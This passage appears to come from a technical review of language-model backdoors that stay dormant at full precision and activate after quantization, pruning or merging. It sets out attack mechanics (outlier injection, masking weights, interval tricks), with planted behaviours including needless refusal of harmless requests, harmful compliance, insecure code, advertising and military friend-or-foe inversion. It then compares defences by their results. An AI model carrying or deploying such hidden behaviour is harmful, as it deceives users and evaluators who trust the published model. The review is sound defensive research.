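The insecure code attack can probably withstand more errors in the quantized weights than the advertising and refusal attacks can. In another test on GGUF, Egashira and colleagues widened the intervals so far that up to about a quarter of the quantized weights could change. The models still wrote insecure code, but the other two attacks no longer worked. GPTQ and HQQ may disturb the planted weights to a similar degree. If so, a GPTQ user in 2025 had some protection against planted advertising and refusals, but much less against planted insecure code.

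### Outliers that switch off part of a model

*Widening the Gap*, which Zhan, Egashira and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, drops the intervals. It relies on the weakness of plain rounding described in the first section, where one very large weight makes the grid too coarse for its neighbours.

Suppose a 4-bit block contains an outlier weight of 14. The integer levels run from −7 to 7, so the step is 14/7 = 2, and every weight smaller than 1 in absolute value rounds to zero. If this outlier were added to the example block, all four of the original weights would round to zero, instead of only −0.05.

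Quantization sets most of the weights around an outlier to zero, so an attacker can use outliers to remove chosen weights from the quantized model but not from the original. The attacker trains most of the model to misbehave and one part to suppress the misbehaviour, then puts outliers into that part. The suppression works at full precision but fails after quantization, and the misbehaviour appears.

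The earlier attacks had to keep the quantized weights almost exactly as the attacker had prepared them. Here the attacker only needs to know which weights will round to zero, which is much easier to predict. GPTQ can try to compensate for a zeroed weight by adjusting its neighbours, but neighbours on the same grid can change only in steps of 2. AWQ might double the −0.31 weight before rounding, but −0.62 still rounds to zero. Different calibration text wouldn't remove the outlier.

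Zhan and colleagues report high success rates for three kinds of planted behaviour against AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF's i-quants, which had all resisted earlier attacks. This result removes most of the reason to treat a calibrated quantizer as a safeguard.

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) independently reran the attack on simpler formats, using the original code, while testing a defence. The table shows how often each model displayed the planted behaviour on 150 prompts.

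| Planted behaviour | Model | Full precision | LLM.int8() | NF4 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning McDonald's | Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 96.0% | 74.7% | 0% |
| Refusing harmless requests | Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Complying with harmful requests | Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 71.3% | 66.0% | 75.3% |

The attack worked in eight of the nine cases, with an average success rate of 68.2%. Older attacks could already reach these formats, so the rerun confirms the mechanism but not that it works against GPTQ, AWQ or i-quants. The attack failed completely under FP4 on one model, which shows that outliers don't work every time.

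Outlier injection isn't always the strongest attack on these simple formats. In the same tests, the quantized Llama-3.2-3B refused an average of 12.7% of harmless requests after the 2024 method, 54% after outlier injection, and 95.1% after Song and colleagues' interval-based method. The main advantage of outlier injection is that it works on quantizers for which nobody can calculate good intervals.

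In the eight successful cases, quantization lowered the attacked models' MMLU scores by at most 2.5 points, a drop that most users would regard as normal. The attack may have been easier to detect in the full-precision models, which already scored below the clean ones. The attacked Qwen2.5-3B scored 60.8 before quantization, while Seo and colleagues measured 65.5 for the clean model. For Llama-3.2-3B, the scores were 59.9 and 62.3. A user who compared the upload with the official release might have noticed the difference, although ordinary fine-tuning can also lower scores by a few points.

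Outliers can help interval-based attacks too. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) considers an attacker who adds outliers throughout a model to enlarge the quantization steps, so that the change caused by quantization is harder to reverse.

### When the attacker guesses the wrong quantizer

An outsider has to guess how a user will quantize a model, but an employee of a supplier might know exactly. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione et al., August 2026) measured how much this knowledge matters for an interval-based attack.

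Two of Dardini and colleagues' models translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. The attacked versions translate correctly at full precision but swap friend and enemy after quantization, so that "Target identified as allied, hold fire" comes out with "enemy" in place of "allied". The researchers prepared the models for 8-bit quantization and then also ran them in other formats.

| Model | 8 bits, as prepared | NF4 | FP4 |
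|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-1.3B | 84.0% | 46.3% | 5.1% |
| M2M100-1.2B | 86.4% | 5.5% | 6.2% |

The figures are the share of friend-or-foe terms that the model inverted. The attack's success can depend heavily on knowing the victim's method. When the attacker guessed the wrong method, the attack almost entirely failed on M2M100, though NLLB still inverted nearly half the terms in NF4. In the paper's main experiment, where the attacker had apparently prepared for NF4 as well, the two models inverted 82.3% and 85.0% of terms in that format.

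An attack prepared for 8 bits can fail at 4 bits, even though the rounding intervals are much wider. The attacker's clean-up training moves each weight by less than an 8-bit interval, so 8-bit rounding erases all of it. At 4 bits, part of the clean-up may survive in a noisier form, as a small unlearning update can, and keep suppressing the planted behaviour. This would also explain why the result depends on the format and the model as well as the number of bits, but Dardini and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

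They also list results for a fourth format, INT4, but these match the FP4 results to three decimal places in all four models they tested. Two different formats are very unlikely to agree so closely, so the software may have run the same format twice.

The attacker also trained a right-wing slant into two models that summarize political texts, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, and then trained it out at full precision. Dardini and colleagues express the slant as a likelihood ratio, where 1 is neutral and higher values lean right. Llama's ratio was 1.288 at 8 bits and 0.877 in NF4, so none of the right-wing slant survived in NF4, and the same was true of Gemma. Dividing Llama's NF4 ratio by its 8-bit ratio would wrongly suggest that 68% of the attack survived, because the neutral value is 1, not 0.

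An attacker can make the attack work better when they guess the wrong format. Limiting which parts of the model the clean-up training could change raised NLLB's result in NF4 from 46.3% to 71.8%, but M2M100's only from 5.5% to 7.3%. Preparing for several formats at once is usually a better option, as the model prepared for nine GGUF formats shows. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* applies the same idea to a malicious adapter. The attackers train it across several quantization methods because they don't know the victim's settings, and the paper reports that the attack also works in settings it was not trained on.

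The percentages from the August study are rough. Dardini and colleagues ran each experiment once, on models with about a billion weights and with messages generated from templates, which probably made the swap easier to learn. At 8 bits, NLLB inverted 56.0% of the terms in the main experiment and 84.0% in the transfer experiment, so the results depend heavily on the set-up. They did not test GGUF, GPTQ or AWQ, and their attack did not use outliers.

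### What quality checks picked up

Translators commonly use BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. Swapping "friendly" for "hostile" can reverse a sentence's meaning, but it has little effect on BLEU because only one word changes.

In the main experiment, quantization lowered NLLB's BLEU score from 22.9 to about 17 in both formats. M2M100 fell from 33.4 to 27.1 at 8 bits and to 31.3 in NF4. The political models lost between 1 and 6 points on selected MMLU questions about law and politics. A strict acceptance test might reject the models with the larger losses, but it would not show that anyone had tampered with them. M2M100 in NF4 lost only about 2 BLEU points while inverting 85% of the friend-or-foe terms.

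Dardini and colleagues say the attack causes these losses at full precision, but their tables show them only after quantization. The tables also omit unattacked models in the same formats, so quantization alone could explain some or all of the loss. If so, even a user who knew what a clean quantized model should score would have had no reason to be suspicious.

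## Models built to turn harmful when pruned

Pruning can trigger hidden behaviour too. Tian and colleagues showed this for image classifiers in 2021, and Egashira and colleagues extended it to language models in October 2025 with *Fewer Weights, More Problems*. Their altered Qwen2.5-7B complied with 9.3% of harmful requests before pruning, and with 93.0% after pruning with Wanda removed half of its weights. An unaltered copy pruned the same way complied with 22.0%.

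### Weights that mask other weights

A pruning method deletes the weights with the lowest importance scores, and an attacker can estimate those scores in advance. The attacker first trains the harmful behaviour into weights that pruning will probably keep. The attacker then trains a small number of weights that pruning will probably delete, so that they cancel the harmful behaviour. The published model behaves well because it has both sets of weights. Pruning deletes the second set, and the harmful behaviour returns.

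For example, suppose a row has the weights −0.15, −0.12, 0.80 and −0.30, and the model complies with a harmful request only when the row's output is above 0.3. If every input is 1, the output is 0.23 and the model refuses. Pruning the half of the weights with the smallest magnitudes removes −0.15 and −0.12, which raises the output to 0.50, so the model complies.

In attacks based on rounding intervals, the same weights carry both behaviours, so the clean-up training can move each weight only a short distance. The pruning attack uses different weights for the two behaviours, and a masking weight can move freely as long as its score stays low. In the example, the weight of −0.15 could take any value between −0.30 and 0.30 and pruning would still delete it. The 2026 outlier attack on GPTQ and AWQ is closer to the pruning attack, because it makes the quantizer round the suppressing weights to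 zero.

The attacker has to choose how many weights to use to hide the behaviour. Using more hides it better, but can also weaken it after pruning. Egashira and colleagues found that very few weights were enough to hide harmful compliance. They suggest this is because the model had already learned to refuse in its original safety training and could easily relearn it. Hiding a tendency to refuse harmless questions took more weights, perhaps because writing a useful answer is harder than declining.

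### Five models and seven ways to prune

The attacker doesn't know how a user will prune the model, so the experiment covered the three methods available in vLLM. Magnitude pruning deleted 20% of the weights, while Wanda and SparseGPT each deleted 20%, 50%, or two of every four weights. The researchers left out magnitude pruning at 50% because it ruins clean models as well, cutting Qwen's average on five ability tests from 71.2 to 24.6.

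The table shows how often each attacked model complied with harmful requests, with the figure for the clean model in brackets.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude, 20% | SparseGPT, 50% | Wanda, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% (0.0%) | 89.3% (0.0%) | 80.3% (0.3%) | 91.0% (1.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% (7.3%) | 92.3% (9.0%) | 36.0% (14.3%) | 92.3% (16.3%) |
| Mistral-7B | 6.7% (43.7%) | 93.7% (44.3%) | 78.3% (54.7%) | 91.7% (53.3%) |
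| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0% (3.0%) | 94.3% (2.7%) | 89.3% (5.0%) | 80.7% (3.7%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% (7.7%) | 95.7% (8.0%) | 86.7% (17.3%) | 93.0% (22.0%) |

Ordinary damage from pruning explains only a small part of the rise in most of these models. Before pruning, the attacked Mistral looked far safer than the original, so a user who compared refusal rates would have preferred the attacked model.

Light pruning was enough to trigger the attack. After Wanda deleted only 20% of their weights, the five attacked models complied with 87% to 96% of harmful requests. Ability tests would have revealed little, since the attacked Qwen averaged 69.5 at that level and the clean one 70.4. Before pruning, the attacked models' average scores were all within 4 points of the originals'. However, Qwen's maths score fell by more than 11 points in the version that hid harmful compliance, which a careful user might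 have noticed.

The other two planted behaviours were even more reliable under Wanda. At 50% sparsity, the attacked models refused 95% to 98% of harmless requests or mentioned McDonald's in 97% to 99% of their answers, depending on what the attacker had planted. The pruning attack also worked on larger models than those in the quantization tests. An attacked Qwen2.5-32B complied with 1.0% of harmful requests before pruning and 90.7% after Wanda pruned it to 50% sparsity, but only 41.0% after SparseGPT.

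### Why ordinary calibration text makes little difference

Wanda and SparseGPT use calibration text to score weights, but the user's choice of text rarely protected the masking weights from pruning. Although the attacker estimated the scores with crawled web pages and the simulated user pruned with Wikipedia text, Wanda at 50% sparsity still deleted at least 99.9% of the masking weights in four of the models and about 98% in OLMo.

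Calibration text affects a Wanda score only through the size of the weight's input. In the example row, −0.15 would outrank −0.30 only if its input were more than twice as large. Real masking weights come from the very bottom of the ranking, so most of them would need a much bigger change in input to avoid being pruned. The attacked Qwen complied with 90.7% of harmful requests when Egashira and colleagues calibrated Wanda on maths questions, and with 91.0% when they used Open Platypus, a collection of reasoning tasks.

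SparseGPT's results depend more on the calibration text. Using Open Platypus lowered Qwen's compliance with harmful requests from 86.7% to 55.0% and its refusals of harmless requests from 67.8% to 28.3%, although maths questions hardly changed either figure. SparseGPT's results are probably weaker than Wanda's because it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones, and so rebuilds part of what the mask did. The number of surviving masking weights can't explain the difference. In Llama, SparseGPT at 50% sparsity deleted 99.8% of the mask, yet the model complied with only 36.0% of harmful requests, compared with 92.3% under Wanda.

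Tests of other abilities fit this explanation. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) deleted 60% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B using different calibration texts. The share of its original ability that the model kept varied by 18.8 percentage points under SparseGPT and by 4.4 under Wanda. They caution that this result doesn't prove that the adjustment step causes SparseGPT's wider spread, and they did not test safety.

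### Refusals as calibration text

SparseGPT tries to preserve the model's behaviour on its calibration text, so a user could include examples of the behaviour they want to keep. Egashira and colleagues tested this safety-aware calibration with 512 samples, each containing several harmful requests and refusals. The table compares it with calibration on Wikipedia text, both at 50% sparsity. Ability is the average score on the five tests.

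| Model | Method | Harmful compliance, Wikipedia | Harmful compliance, refusals | Ability, Wikipedia | Ability, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SparseGPT | 86.7% | 3.7% | 56.0 | 52.6 |
| | Wanda | 93.0% | 90.3% | 55.2 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SparseGPT | 36.0% | 0.1% | 43.7 | 39.5 |
| | Wanda | 92.3% | 93.3% | 38.6 | 37.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | SparseGPT | 89.3% | 1.0% | 47.8 | 44.6 |
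| | Wanda | 80.7% | 86.7% | 46.6 | 45.0 |

(The 0.1% is probably a slip, since one request out of 300 would be 0.3%.)

The example row shows why SparseGPT and Wanda differ so much. The unpruned model refuses the harmful request because the masking weights hold the output at 0.23. SparseGPT deletes those weights and adjusts the others to preserve the unpruned model's output on the calibration text. It can keep the output at 0.23 by changing 0.80 to 0.665 and −0.30 to −0.435, so the remaining weights now produce the refusal. Wanda uses the same text only to rank the weights. The masking weights still rank lowest, so Wanda deletes them and leaves 0.80 and −0.30 unchanged.

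In Chhabra and Khalili's tests, calibrating Wanda on refusal text did help it preserve refusals against adversarial suffixes. Their models had not been tampered with, so some of the weights behind refusals probably scored close to the cutoff, where changing the calibration text could keep them from being pruned. The attacker deliberately avoids weights close to the cutoff.

Safety-aware calibration lowered ability scores by an average of 3.6 points with SparseGPT and 0.9 with Wanda. Part of the drop may come from calibrating only on refusals. Xu and colleagues found that an even mixture of general text, common-sense questions, code and maths preserved more overall ability under SparseGPT than any single source they tried, so adding general text to the refusals might reduce the loss. Nobody seems to have tested whether refusals mixed with general text would still stop the attack.

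The test also favoured the defender because the refusals came from the same collection that the attacker had used for training, although the final test used other requests. The user also has to guess what the attacker planted. Examples of refusals would do little to reveal planted advertising, and if the attacker had trained the model to refuse harmless questions, they could make the problem worse.

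### Restoring weights and retraining

Another defence is to restore the masking weights. Egashira and colleagues restored about a tenth of the weights that pruning would have deleted, and chose them in two ways. In the ideal version, they knew exactly which weights formed the mask. In the practical version, they chose the weights with the lowest scores in the published model.

| Model | Method | No weights restored | Mask restored | Lowest-scoring weights restored |
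|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SparseGPT | 86.7% | 3.7% | 34.0% |
| | Wanda | 93.0% | 14.0% | 75.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SparseGPT | 36.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| | Wanda | 92.3% | 1.3% | 35.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | SparseGPT | 89.3% | 2.7% | 54.7% |
| | Wanda | 80.7% | 5.0% | 71.0% |

Restoring the real mask brought back most refusals, which is strong evidence that the attack works as described. The practical version helped much less because training the mask raises its weights' scores. The weights still score low enough to be pruned, but many are no longer at the very bottom. Someone with the model from before the attack could recalculate the old scores, but could also just prune that model instead.

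Retraining worked better. After deleting two of every four weights from the attacked Qwen, the researchers fine-tuned the remaining ones. Training on ordinary instructions improved the model's general ability but left its harmful compliance in place. When half of the training samples were refusals of harmful requests, compliance fell almost to zero within five training steps, and ability improved about as much as with ordinary instructions. Adding refusals avoids the loss of ability that came with safety-aware calibration, but the user still has to know which behaviour to train against. Quantizing the pruned model did little to reduce harmful compliance. In the version pruned with Wanda, it fell from 76.7% to 75.7% in an 8-bit format and to 69.3% with 4-bit GPTQ.

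### One model with several triggers

The 2025 attack works only if pruning deletes particular weights, but a later method doesn't have this requirement. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) trained models to behave well as published but badly after pruning, quantization or merging, which combines the weights of two or more models. The attacker simulates these changes during training, so many different changes can trigger the bad behavior in a single published model.

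Before any change, the attacked Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 6% of harmful requests. It failed to refuse 94% after Wanda deleted 20% of its weights, 83% after SparseGPT deleted the same share, and 95% after ShortGPT removed about a tenth of its blocks, the repeated groups of layers that make up the model. When quantized to NF4, it failed to refuse 76%. Across four models, three planted behaviours and 13 kinds of change, the attack success rate was at least 20% in 137 of 156 cases.

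Planted advertising was less reliable. It appeared in 2% of Llama's answers when Wanda deleted 10% of the weights, 47% at 20% sparsity and 98% at 30%. At 20%, the rate also varied from 27% to 65% depending on the calibration text, whereas the results of the specialized attack on Qwen at that level barely changed with the text. The combined attack can also be easier to notice beforehand. The Llama model with hidden harmful compliance kept about 91% of the original's ability, compared with almost 99% in the pruning-only attack.

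This method makes retraining a riskier defence. In a preliminary test, Zhan and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning could trigger the planted behaviour instead of removing it. The attack also worked with several compression methods the attacker had not simulated, which suggests the model had learned to misbehave after many kinds of weight change.

There is a mathematical limit on how small such a change can be. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, show that a change Δθ to a classifier's weights can alter its answer on a given input only if

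γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖₂

Here γ is how far the correct answer's score exceeds the next-best score, and L is the most that the scores can change per unit of change in the weights. If γ is 3 and L is 10, compression must change the weights by a total of at least 0.21 to trigger a backdoor on that input. The guarantee covers one input at a time and depends on an accurate value of L, which Evans and Tanner have to estimate for trained networks. It therefore can't rule out such a backdoor in a chat model, which might receive any prompt.

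### Accidental loss of refusals

The pruning experiment also tested clean models, which no attacker had altered. At 20% sparsity, none of the three pruning methods changed harmful compliance by more than 2 percentage points in any of the five models. At 50%, Wanda raised it by 14 points in Qwen and 9 in Llama, but by less than 2 in Gemma and OLMo. Deleting two of every four weights raised compliance more, from 7.3% to 29.3% in Llama and from 43.7% to 70.0% in Mistral.

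Pruning also reduced general ability. Wanda at 50% cut Qwen's average score from 71.2 to 57.0, and the two-of-four pattern cut it to 37.6. An ordinary quality check would have flagged these models, unlike several of the quantized ones in Kadadekar's audit. But severe damage can make a model look safe. After magnitude pruning at 50%, Qwen complied with only 5.7% of harmful requests, fewer than before pruning, but it could no longer solve any of the maths problems in the test.

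Deleting a few well-chosen weights can do much more damage to refusals. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored every weight in Llama-2-7B-Chat for its importance to refusing harmful requests and to following ordinary instructions. They then deleted weights that scored high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. Removing less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests, originally 58%, stayed above 50%. Removing less than 1% was enough when the requests came with adversarial suffixes or unusual sampling settings.

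When Wei and colleagues skipped the subtraction and deleted all the weights with the highest safety scores, including those that also mattered for ordinary instructions, accuracy dropped to about 35%. Some weights serve both purposes because a model has to understand a request to refuse it.

This was a deliberate search. Ordinary pruning would be unlikely to remove exactly the same weights, although calibrating it on general text makes their removal more likely. A follow-up, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), describes a way to reduce refusals by a similar amount while deleting only about 1/2,600 as many weights.

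In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) try to make refusals depend on more weights. They gradually delete safety-critical weights during fine-tuning and train the rest of the model to refuse in their place. In tests on four models, this lowered the success of some attacks by up to 90%. Freezing the important weights is not enough to protect refusals from later fine-tuning. When Wei and colleagues froze two thirds of Llama-2's weights, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still raised attack success to 89%, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen.

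Removing whole blocks is cruder than deleting single weights. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the blocks from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. Each model's safety score was the average of its refusal rate on unsafe prompts and its answer rate on harmless ones, so chance was 50%. After pruning, the models kept only 29% to 64% of their original lead over chance. They also lost almost all their ability to do maths and call software tools, so they would need further training before anyone used them. The researchers retrained them on answers from the unpruned models, including answers to harmful requests. Llama-3.2-1B then averaged 83% of its original scores across six abilities, including safety.

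Pruning methods can also protect refusals from the start. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), ordinary pruning that removed 30% of Llama-2-7B-Chat left it accepting 35.3% of the prompts it should have refused. A version that spared the parts most involved in refusals reduced this to 21.6%. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) instead repairs models after pruning. It restores safety-critical weights in models that handle both images and text, and can generally recover more than 27% of the lost safety.

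### When pruning strengthens refusals

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, found that light pruning can make a model refuse harmful requests more often. They combined 225 harmful tasks with ten jailbreak templates, such as instructions to play a character without morals. When they used the pruning method Wanda to delete 20% of the weights in the attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others, Llama-2-Chat's refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5%. Deleting 30% made the model less safe than the original. Vicuna, which had less safety training, improved moderately, and Mistral hardly changed.

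Their explanation is that pruning concentrates the model's attention, so the role-play distracts it less from the harmful task. Attention between the words of the harmful task peaked at 20% sparsity, as did refusals. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because all 2,250 prompts were harmful and a general tendency to refuse anything written like a jailbreak would have produced the same result. Kaya saw that tendency in a 4-bit Llama.

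Other tests also showed little clear benefit from pruning. On another list of harmful tasks in the same kind of templates, the original Llama-2 already refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts, and pruning added at most seven refusals. Against automatically generated suffixes, the original and the version with 40% sparsity each resisted six of ten attacks, while the version with 30% sparsity resisted all ten. With only ten attacks per version, that improvement could easily be chance.

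Choosing which weights to delete by their effect on safety produces larger gains. Wei and colleagues found that deleting the weights with the lowest safety scores made Llama-2 slightly more resistant to attack, while deleting weights at random made it less safe. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) searches for and deletes weights that promote unsafe answers, which raised the refusal rate on one dataset from 55.7% to 93.2%.

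## Removing hidden behaviour before or after quantization

An attacker who hides harmful behaviour until quantization has to publish a full-precision model that behaves well. The defender can therefore try to make the quantized copy behave like the published model, without knowing what the attacker planted. Several methods that need little compute do this well against attacks based on rounding intervals, but most of them fail against outlier injection.

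### Adding random noise to the weights

The simplest defence is to add a small random number to every weight before quantizing. Ma and colleagues found that this weakened the attack on image classifiers, and Egashira and colleagues tried it on the Phi-2 model they had trained to write insecure code once quantized. The table shows the results under LLM.int8(). HumanEval measures general coding ability.

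| Noise (standard deviation) | Secure code, full precision | Secure code, 8 bits | HumanEval, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 18.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.0001 | 97.9% | 32.6% | 47.0% |
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 97.5% | 47.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 13.8% |

Noise of 0.001 removed the planted behaviour without visibly harming the model, but noise of 0.01 ruined it. The ruined model scored 98.8% for secure code, probably only because a scanner finds few known flaws in code that doesn't work.

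The example block shows why noise helps. After the attacker's clean-up training, the block's last three weights are −0.30, 0.17 and 0.05. Each is inside its rounding interval but within 0.01 of an edge, because the training has pushed it about as far as the interval allows. Plain rounding undoes those changes, but if noise raises 0.17 to 0.18, that weight crosses the edge and rounds to 0.234 instead.

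A weight right next to a rounding boundary will land on either side about equally often. Its average value after rounding is close to its full-precision value, so on average the effect of the clean-up training survives. Each weight still has a random error, but these errors mostly cancel over thousands of weights, while the attacker's coordinated shifts add up.

The noise has to be large enough to push weights across a rounding boundary. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average rounding interval is about 0.0007 wide under LLM.int8() and ten times wider in NF4. On image classifiers, the same noise tended to work less well at 4 bits than at 8 bits. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* reports that noise of 0.001 cut one attack's success rate on MobileNetV2 from 97% to 6% at 8 bits, but only to 83% at 4 bits. Language models did not show this pattern consistently.

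The right amount of noise also depends on the model. In tests on GGUF, Qwen2.5-3B needed noise of 0.001. For Llama-3.1-8B, 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 noticeably reduced its general ability. The level varied more between models than between formats. A user who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't tell when the noise has removed it, and could only add as much as possible without noticeably reducing the model's general ability. Choosing the noise level this way fits the results for Phi-2 and both GGUF models, but nobody seems to have tested it.

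Adding noise requires only the full-precision model and a way to measure its ability. Egashira and colleagues did not test this defence against an attacker who expected it, and they warn that the noise could have effects that benchmarks miss.

### Subtracting the change that quantization makes

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after training on a task and its weights before. Adding the vector to a model can give it the skill, and subtracting the vector can take the skill away. *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, published in June 2026, applies this idea to quantization. If W is the full-precision model and Q(W) the quantized one, quantization has changed the weights by

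δ = Q(W) − W

In an attacked model, this change turns good behaviour into bad, so the paper treats it as a task vector for the planted behaviour. Its method, QVec, moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction and then quantizes the result:

W′ = W − αδ

With α = 0.3, the example weight of 0.17 moves up to 0.186, then rounds up to 0.234 instead of down to 0.117. The other two weights also cross their rounding boundaries. The block's output after quantization changes from the −0.234 the attacker had set to 0.117, which overshoots the full-precision output of −0.08.

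QVec selects weights near the edges of their intervals. On an evenly spaced grid with α = 0.3, a weight crosses the boundary only if it is at least 77% of the way there from its level. In a clean model with evenly spread weights, about 23% would still cross and round to the wrong level.

The method removed nearly all planted advertising from Gemma-2B, cutting mentions of McDonald's from 80–93% of replies to 0.07% in all three formats tested. In NF4, however, the model's MMLU score also fell from 38.9 to 31.9. In FP4, the method reduced refusals of harmless requests from 60.7% to 10.3%, but noise reduced them further, to 3.7%.

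The results for insecure code suggest the same overshoot as the example. In FP4, an attacked StarCoder-1B wrote secure code 3.4% of the time. QVec raised this rate to 90.0%, well above the attacked model's 76.8% at full precision. Noise instead raised it to 66.9%, which the paper describes as insufficient, but an untampered StarCoder-1B scored only 64.1% in Egashira and colleagues' tests.

The direction of the correction matters as well as its size. When the researchers shuffled the values of δ within each layer, the best α was about 0.8, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the real δ.

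QVec needs the full-precision model, a quantizer and a small set of test questions. According to the paper, it needs no examples of the attack, but the procedure for choosing α uses them when available. The procedure tries several values of α, discards any that reduce accuracy too much, and picks the one with the lowest attack success. Without attack examples, the user can't do the last step. The paper also excludes methods such as GPTQ that adapt their rounding to data, and altered quantization software such as QuRA's.

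### Changing the direction of rounding

Earlier defences changed the quantizer. *Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) traced these attacks on image classifiers to rounding every weight to its nearest level. Its method, EFRAP, learns which weights to round the other way. It favours weights with large rounding errors, since an attacker is likely to have moved them, but also aims to preserve each layer's activations. It therefore needs sample images as well as the full-precision model.

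*Quantization as a Malicious Task* reports that EFRAP cut attack success on a ResNet-18 network from above 96% to between 0.3% and 6.8%, with little loss of accuracy. The method did badly on a 4-bit MobileNetV2, where 38.6% of attacks still succeeded and accuracy fell from 32.6% to 19.5%.

In *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation*, the same group (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) then tried correcting the activations directly. They found that quantizing an attacked classifier shifts the activations of the neurons behind the backdoor even on normal images, though less than on images with the trigger. Their method realigns the quantized model's activations with the original's, and they report that it also resists attackers who adapt to it. Part of the method relies on batch normalization statistics, which many image classifiers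 store but language models generally don't have.

Two methods from 2026 apply related ideas to language models. QuantGuard uses 1,000 harmless examples to learn how to round the weights, and FlipGuard alters the weights that have the largest rounding errors.

### How ReQOR repairs a quantized model

ReQOR, Seo and colleagues' defence, corrects the quantized model's output without changing its weights. The defender needs the full-precision model, its quantized copy and 50 harmless prompts, but no knowledge of the attack and no further training.

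The quantized model first answers the prompts, writing up to 16 tokens for each. At every weight matrix that the method repairs, the software records the input x and computes the output with both the full-precision weights W and the quantized weights Ŵ. The difference is

c(x) = Wx − Ŵx

Both versions of the matrix get the same input, taken from the quantized model's run. The quantized model's activations have drifted from the original's by the later layers, so giving each version its own input would mix that drift with the error from the matrix itself.

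The next step is singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a collection of vectors. If the columns of a matrix B are the directions in which the differences are largest, the repaired output is

Ŵx + BBᵀ(W − Ŵ)x

Multiplying by BBᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along those directions. Suppose a matrix has two outputs, and the differences on the harmless prompts all point along (0.6, 0.8). On a new prompt, the full-precision output exceeds the quantized one by (1.0, 0.5). The repair adds back (0.6, 0.8) and leaves an error of (0.4, −0.3), which is less than half the size of the original difference.

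The software can compute Bᵀ(W − Ŵ) in advance. The user then stores two thin matrices for each repaired weight matrix, in the same form as a LoRA adapter, and no longer needs the full-precision model.

Harmless prompts can expose a hidden tendency to help with crimes. Rounding erases the attacker's clean-up training on every prompt, so part of what is missing also shows up in the outputs on ordinary text. In three attacked models, the largest direction accounted for 32% to 40% of the total squared difference, against 16% to 25% in clean versions of the same models. Restoring that one direction in each matrix removed the planted behaviour in all nine tests. Restoring 32 random directions from the same set hardly helped; one attacked Gemma-2-2B still complied with 85% of harmful requests, down from 89%.

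The subject of the prompts mattered little in those three models, where everyday conversations, maths problems and coding tasks all worked. In two harder cases, between 1% and 11% of attacks still succeeded after a repair with 32 directions, depending on the prompts.

Seo and colleagues prove that QERA, an existing method for recovering accuracy lost to quantization, gives the same correction under certain conditions if it uses the same inputs. When QERA restored one direction in an attacked Gemma, 6.7% of attacks still succeeded if it used inputs from the full-precision model, but none did if it used inputs from text that the quantized model had generated.

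### Results and the cost in memory

Seo and colleagues tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights against three interval-based attacks, developed by Egashira and colleagues (2024), Dong and colleagues, and Song and colleagues. The attacker planted advertising, needless refusals or harmful compliance. The second column of the table shows each defence's worst result across all combinations of model, attack and behaviour, after averaging over LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4. The third column shows the average for outlier injection, and the last shows how each defence changed the MMLU scores of models attacked with the interval-based methods.

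| Defence | Interval attacks, highest success rate | Outlier injection, average success rate | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 68.2% | – |
| Noise of 0.001 | 10.9% | 58.7% | −2.7 to +0.7 |
| QVec | 6.2% | 65.6% | −11.4 to −4.9 |
| QuantGuard | 63.0% | 69.4% | −0.3 to +1.4 |
| FlipGuard | 33.1% | not tested | −2.9 to −0.4 |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 11.8% | 6.9% | +0.5 to +2.3 |
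| ReQOR, all directions | 11.3% | 0.3% | +0.9 to +3.2 |

Against interval attacks, ReQOR is not clearly better than noise or QVec at removing the behaviour, but it has the advantage of improving the model's general ability, because its correction also undoes some ordinary rounding error. These tests used a fixed α of 0.3 for QVec, so its losses might be smaller if the user tuned α for each model.

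ReQOR with all directions let at most 4.4% of attacks succeed under the two older methods. Its worst result was against Song and colleagues' attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B under LLM.int8(), where it cut refusals of harmless requests from 54.7% to 30.7%, while QuantGuard cut them to 1.3% and QVec to 3.3%. For the same attack and model in NF4, ReQOR cut refusals from 62.7% to 2.7%.

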